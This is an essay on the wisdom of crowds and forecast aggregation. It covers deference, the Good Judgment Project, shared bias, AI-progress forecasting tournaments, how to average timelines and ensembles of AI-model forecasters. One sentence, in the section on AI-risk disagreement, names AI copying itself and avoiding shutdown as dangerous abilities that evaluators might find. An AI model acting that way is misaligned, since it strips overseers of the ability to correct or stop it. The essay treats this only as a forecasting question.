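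Yudkowsky did defer to some people. He and a colleague, Anna Salamon, once disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, the money or effort they have already spent and can't recover. She wanted to improvise a class and see what happened, but he spent two months writing a careful script, which failed. She had understood his reasons and still advised against the script, but he had judged himself more likely to be right. He concluded that he was no better than she was at telling which of them was thinking more clearly, and from then on he hesitated to disagree with her. He noted that deferring to reputation would not have helped, because outsiders at the time would have trusted him over her.

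The dreaming example shows that evidence about oneself can legitimately count, but it is an unusually easy case. Forecasting research gives a better idea of the hard ones. Between 2011 and 2015 the Good Judgment Project, a university research group, recruited volunteers to predict political events in tournaments funded by a US intelligence agency. Ungar, Mellers and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, reported that the volunteers had some idea of when they knew little, but were relatively poor at judging how their knowledge compared with that of the other volunteers. Giving more weight to people who rated their own expertise highly helped only marginally.

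But the forecasters did differ in skill. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events, describes forecasting skill as surprisingly consistent over two years. A person with a long record of scored predictions can therefore have good reason to deny that she is a random member of the group. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had a similar reason, having scored 85 on a chemistry exam on which the class averaged about 42. Feeling sure is not enough, and on many of the questions people argue about, nobody has scored their predictions.

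### Does discussion beat averaging?

Yudkowsky assumed that the professor's students would be wise to talk. The Good Judgment Project tested a version of that assumption. Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,000 forecasters to twelve conditions, which combined three kinds of training with four ways of working. Some forecasters worked alone, and some saw the spread of other people's forecasts but could not communicate. Others bet on events in prediction markets, where the price serves as the forecast. The rest worked online in teams of 15 to 20 and had to justify their forecasts to their teammates.

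Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, report that teams beat independent forecasters in each of the tournament's four years. The researchers scored the forecasts by squared error, the loss under which averaging is certain to beat a random member. Even so, the teams' combined forecasts were more accurate than those of people working alone. Seeing other people's numbers without their reasons also helped, but less.

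Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, analysed 982 participants from the second and third years and found that members of ordinary teams did only slightly better than people working alone. Teams of top forecasters did much better, but that could be because their members were already better forecasters. The researchers therefore compared people who had just made the top 2% of their condition, which earned them an invitation to a top team, with people who had just missed it. The invitation improved accuracy the next year by 0.265 standard deviations of forecasters' scores on a question (standard error 0.035). The comparison does not show whether top teams argued better or just had more information to share, and their members also received training.

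There is some evidence that discussion does something averaging can't. *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021) presents a statistical model in which forecasts can improve through less systematic error, less random error or more use of valid information. Using this model, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing random error (*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*). The project had tried training people, putting them in teams and grouping the best forecasters together. In a passage that the blog Commoncog quotes, Satopää says that only teamwork seems to have reduced bias. But according to Mellers and colleagues, more than half of the accuracy gained from the three measures came from reducing random error, which averaging also does.

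The same data contain a parallel to Finney's coin example. When forecasters work separately, each has only part of the evidence and stays cautious, so their average is too close to 50%. Mellers and colleagues describe correcting this by moving the average further from 50%, for example from 70% to 90%. Large crowds of independent forecasters needed a large correction, and ordinary teams needed a smaller one. Teams of the best forecasters needed none, because their members had already shared what they knew.

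Groups can also make errors worse. Horowitz and colleagues cite a 1996 review in which groups were more prone to bias than individuals in most experiments. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) studied 600 people in groups of four, who estimated the temperature of a room in each of 25 rounds. They saw a thermometer that was always right, though the researchers had told them it might not be. From the second round they also saw one another's previous estimates, but could not discuss them. The true value lay between 50 and 250 on a scale without units, and the first estimates averaged 14 to 18 too low, perhaps because the higher numbers seemed implausible for a room.

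Groups that began with a larger shared bias later made worse predictions. In a model with both measures, the group's starting bias predicted a member's later error more strongly (coefficient 0.592) than the member's own starting bias did (0.162). These coefficients are hard to compare because the group's bias includes the member's own. When the researchers used only the other three members' bias, they could no longer reliably tell which of the two predicted more. People in groups with a larger shared bias also gave more weight to their peers' estimates (0.051, p = 0.00043). These findings are correlations, since the starting biases were not assigned at random.

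The researchers randomised how errors entered the messages between group members. When each member saw a separately distorted version of the others' estimates, groups spent 10.0% of rounds clustered around a wrong value. When everyone saw the same distorted version, the figure was 21.7%. With undistorted messages it was 16.2%, which was not reliably different from the 21.7%.

These people exchanged numbers without reasons, so the experiment is only weak evidence against the kind of conversation Yudkowsky recommended. It gives more reason to be wary of deference. Lewis saw a related danger in his own proposal. Suppose Adam's opinion is 0.8, and Beatrice has already moved from 0.4 to 0.6 out of respect for him. Charlie, whose own view is 0.4, then asks them both. His average will be 0.6, although the average of the three original opinions is 0.53, because he has counted part of Adam's opinion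 twice. Lewis proposed that people report what they would think on their own separately from what they believe after deferring. A majority opinion is better evidence when the people in the majority have done this, so anyone who plans to defer to it has a reason to find out whether they have.

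## How much error do crowds share, and what does that mean for AI forecasts?

Averaging a crowd's estimates does not remove the error its members share, and the size of that error can differ greatly between questions even when the same people answer them. In *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, Nobre and Fontanari (2020) asked science and engineering students in São Paulo to guess three quantities. A group of 139 students guessed the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book, and 105 students guessed the number of candies in a jar. All three averages were too low.

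| | True value | Mean guess | Error of the mean | Guesses worse than the mean | Squared bias as a share of average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper strip | 22.4 cm | 22.0 cm | 1.8% | 85% | about 1% |
| Candies | 636 | 531 | 16.5% | 70% | about 18% |
| Book pages | 784 | 561 | 28.4% | 63% | about 55% |

The last column applies the bias-variance decomposition to the spread of the guesses. For the paper strip, nearly all of a typical student's error was individual, so averaging removed it. For the book, more than half of the error was shared: the mean was 223 pages too low, and the standard deviation of the guesses was about 202 pages. Yudkowsky's real-world counterpart to the professor's hint is a shared bias larger than the individual variation, so it does occur with ordinary questions.

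Nobre and Fontanari also drew thousands of random groups of different sizes from these guesses. For the candies, groups of five had the best chance of producing a mean within 5% of the truth, at 14%. A single random guess was more likely to come that close than the mean of 20 or more guesses. The means of large groups settle near 531, below the true count of 636, while those of small groups vary more and sometimes land near the true count by luck. For the paper strip, larger groups always had a better chance. Under squared error, larger groups do better on average in both cases, so the candy result depends on using a loss function that counts only whether the mean is close to the truth.

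The diversity of a group's guesses barely predicted its error. For the candies, the correlation between the two stayed within 0.07 of zero. For the paper strip, it ranged from 0.28 in groups of ten to −0.11 in groups of sixty. Reia and Fontanari, in *Wisdom of crowds: much ado about nothing*, examined five decades of professional economists' forecasts collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and found that the average tended to be less accurate when the economists disagreed more. The average beat most of the individual economists in fewer than 70% of cases. Both papers suggest that crowds have a reputation for wisdom because people pay selective attention to their successes, as Yudkowsky had suspected about the jar of beans.

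### A tournament with scored answers

Forecasts about AI are harder to test because the answers aren't known until years later. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve predictions, brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Others were "superforecasters", people who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts.

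Three of the AI questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another question was when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

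| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Averaging the two groups' forecasts could not have fixed this error. Their probabilities for MATH, 9.3% and 21.4%, were both too low, so any average of them would also have been too low. The Good Judgment Project improved its forecasts by moving the average further from 50%, but that would have made these forecasts worse, because they were already on the wrong side of 50%.

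Across the 38 questions as a whole, taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual performance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. But the median did not clearly beat a simple formula that extended the current trend.

The four surprises in a row are weaker evidence of a lasting bias against AI progress than they seem, because the same advances in AI improved performance on all four. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening. If they were so closely linked that an Olympiad gold guaranteed the rest, the chance would be 2.3%, or about one in 43. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, so the four results are stronger evidence than one surprise but much weaker than four independent ones.

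Similar results predate the tournament. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the researcher Jacob Steinhardt recalls that professional forecasters he had commissioned also underestimated progress, with actual performance in the far right tail of their predictions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which reviews this work, adds that superforecasters' predictions were still too low in the second year, although those of machine learning researchers had improved. This makes a lasting bias among superforecasters more plausible. But Steinhardt's two most notable benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, were also in the tournament, so the two sets of results largely reflect the same surprises.

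The tournament's forecasters made the opposite error about climate technology, where they expected too much progress, so they did not share a general pessimism about technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen.

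A different crowd did much better on AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, recruited mostly through social media and an AI newsletter, who predicted results for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual figure was 40.7%. Their forecasts were somewhat too high on a test of software engineering (88% against 80.9%) and much too low on one of cybersecurity (62% against 82%). They also expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were not a random sample. But their results show that the shared error depends on who is in the crowd and what the question is, so it is risky to correct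 the next forecast by the size of the last miss.

Forecasters' track records have so far been little help in deciding whose views on the largest risks deserve more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accuracy on short-run questions therefore supports neither the people who worried most about AI nor those who worried least. A larger set of AI questions might still show a difference in accuracy between the two groups.

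### One probability from two groups

When opinions are far apart, the choice of average can matter more than any individual forecast. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes a project with 22 participants, 11 concerned about AI and 11 sceptical. The concerned participants were domain experts, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse of population or the economy lasting at least a million years. The final medians were 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics.

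The arithmetic mean of these numbers is about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds is 1.7%:

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173, or odds of about 1 to 58

Someone who thinks each group is equally likely to have the right probability should use the arithmetic mean. The result then barely depends on how sceptical the sceptics are. If they had said one in a million instead of 0.12%, the arithmetic mean would still be 10%, but the geometric mean of the odds would fall to 0.05%. Very small probabilities strongly affect the geometric mean, which is useful if the people stating them can tell one in a thousand from one in a million, but harmful otherwise.

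The log score can't show in advance which forecast is better, since the 10% forecast scores better only if there is a catastrophe. A government that wanted "the view of the forecasters" could therefore choose either of two numbers that differ by a factor of six, without learning anything new about AI.

Discussion did not remove the need to choose, because the two groups' forecasts stayed far apart. The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking, with a median of 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned group. They learned to summarise one another's arguments well, but the concerned group's median moved only from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their forecasts. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered theirs attributed the change to the attention that policymakers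 and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The groups also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with medians of 40% and 30% for a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI. Much of their disagreement was about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The average of those dates, around 2248, is about two centuries from both.

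### Averaging timelines

Forecasts of when something will happen add another difficulty, which Hanson had illustrated with the sides and volume of a cube. Suppose one person expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, in 5 years, and another expects it in 45. The mean is 25 years. But an expected wait of 5 years can also be stated as a rate of 1/5 per year, and a wait of 45 years as a rate of 1/45. Averaging the rates gives

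(1/5 + 1/45)/2 = 1/9

which corresponds to a wait of 9 years. The two people have not changed their minds, but the crowd now expects AGI 16 years sooner.

Averaging their full probability distributions, as Hanson proposed, avoids this dependence on units. If each person thinks that the chance of AGI arriving is constant over time, the pooled distribution has a mean wait of 25 years but gives an even chance that AGI will arrive within about 8.7 years. The long waits that the second person considers likely raise the mean much more than the median. The average rate of 1/9 holds only at the start. Each year without AGI is evidence against the person who expected it in 5 years, so after ten such years the pooled rate has fallen to about 1/21. Anyone who quotes a crowd's timeline therefore has to specify how they pooled the forecasts and whether they are giving a mean or a median.

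The most recent large survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), reports medians from a panel that answered questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

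These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel will not recognise AGI this century, so someone who accepts both of the experts' medians should put the probability of AGI by 2050 at 40%, not 50%.

The two groups' forecasts are only three years apart, but they could still share a large bias. Two forecasts that are both twenty years too late can agree as closely as two that are both right. Disagreement is the part of the error that people can measure in advance, while shared bias can be measured only once the answer is known.

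In the same survey, the panel also predicted the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and members of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research organisation METR added a new model that reached 3.1 hours. The three groups had agreed closely, but with more than seven months of the year left, AI had already passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two.

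Forecasters also tend to change their minds together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) describes well-known forecasters shortening their timelines in 2023 and 2024 and lengthening them in 2025. Everyone in the collection who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. This is reasonable if they are all responding to the same news, but it means ten such forecasts contain less information than ten independent ones.

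### Crowds of AI models

AI models now make forecasts themselves, and a person can ask several of them the same question in a minute. How much this helps depends on the correlation between their errors. Suppose *n* forecasters have equally variable errors, with no shared bias on average, and every pair of errors has the correlation *ρ*. Then averaging them reduces the squared error as much as averaging this number of independent forecasters would:

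*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If *ρ* is zero, three forecasters count as three. If it is one, they count as one.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to three models from different companies: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters (Spiro gives 1.3), and adding more equally similar models could never raise that above 1.3. All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average.

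The models' errors can be highly correlated even if the models reason differently. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because each outcome would differ from both forecasts by the same amount. The reason for the correlation makes little difference to how much averaging helps. Much of the error was also avoidable, since the Metaculus crowd had about half the squared error of the best model on the same questions.

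Those models are old by now, but newer ones have a similar problem. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on 113 questions and looked for the best way to combine five forecasts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave such similar predictions that removing either one from the best combination lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, on a scale where a forecast of 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing Grok 4 lowered it by about 1.7 points, even though Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, because its predictions were less like the others'. The researchers chose the best combination using the same questions on which they scored it, so the exact margins may be partly due to luck.

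Simple averaging did worse in Douven's *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026). Douven asked 15 models for probabilities without letting them search the internet. On 94 questions whose answers came too late to be in any model's training data, the arithmetic mean had an average squared error of 0.313, whereas answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. A formula with model weights fitted to older questions scored 0.241. The weights tended to be higher for models whose errors were less correlated with the rest, but were hardly any higher for more accurate models. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so a high probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

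Better models may not solve the problem of shared error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which more capable models had more strongly correlated errors. Their average can still be more accurate because each model makes smaller errors, but averaging in a second or third model would then help less.

People who consult these models could come to share the models' errors too. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the answers that the AI models later gave, but most of that movement could have been towards the truth, as more information became available. After allowing for this, Spiro found no statistically significant influence from AI, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of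 the size Spiro estimated. Metaculus users are also experienced forecasters, who may be less likely than most people to copy a chatbot's answer.

The influence may have run mainly from people to models. When Spiro sorted the questions into five subjects, the models were too confident of a yes on largely the same subjects as people had been *before* ChatGPT (a correlation of 0.87). With only five subjects, this could be chance (p = 0.053). But models learn from what people write, so it would not be surprising if they had picked up the same biases. If so, someone who asks an AI model to check a forecast may mistake an error that people already shared for independent confirmation.
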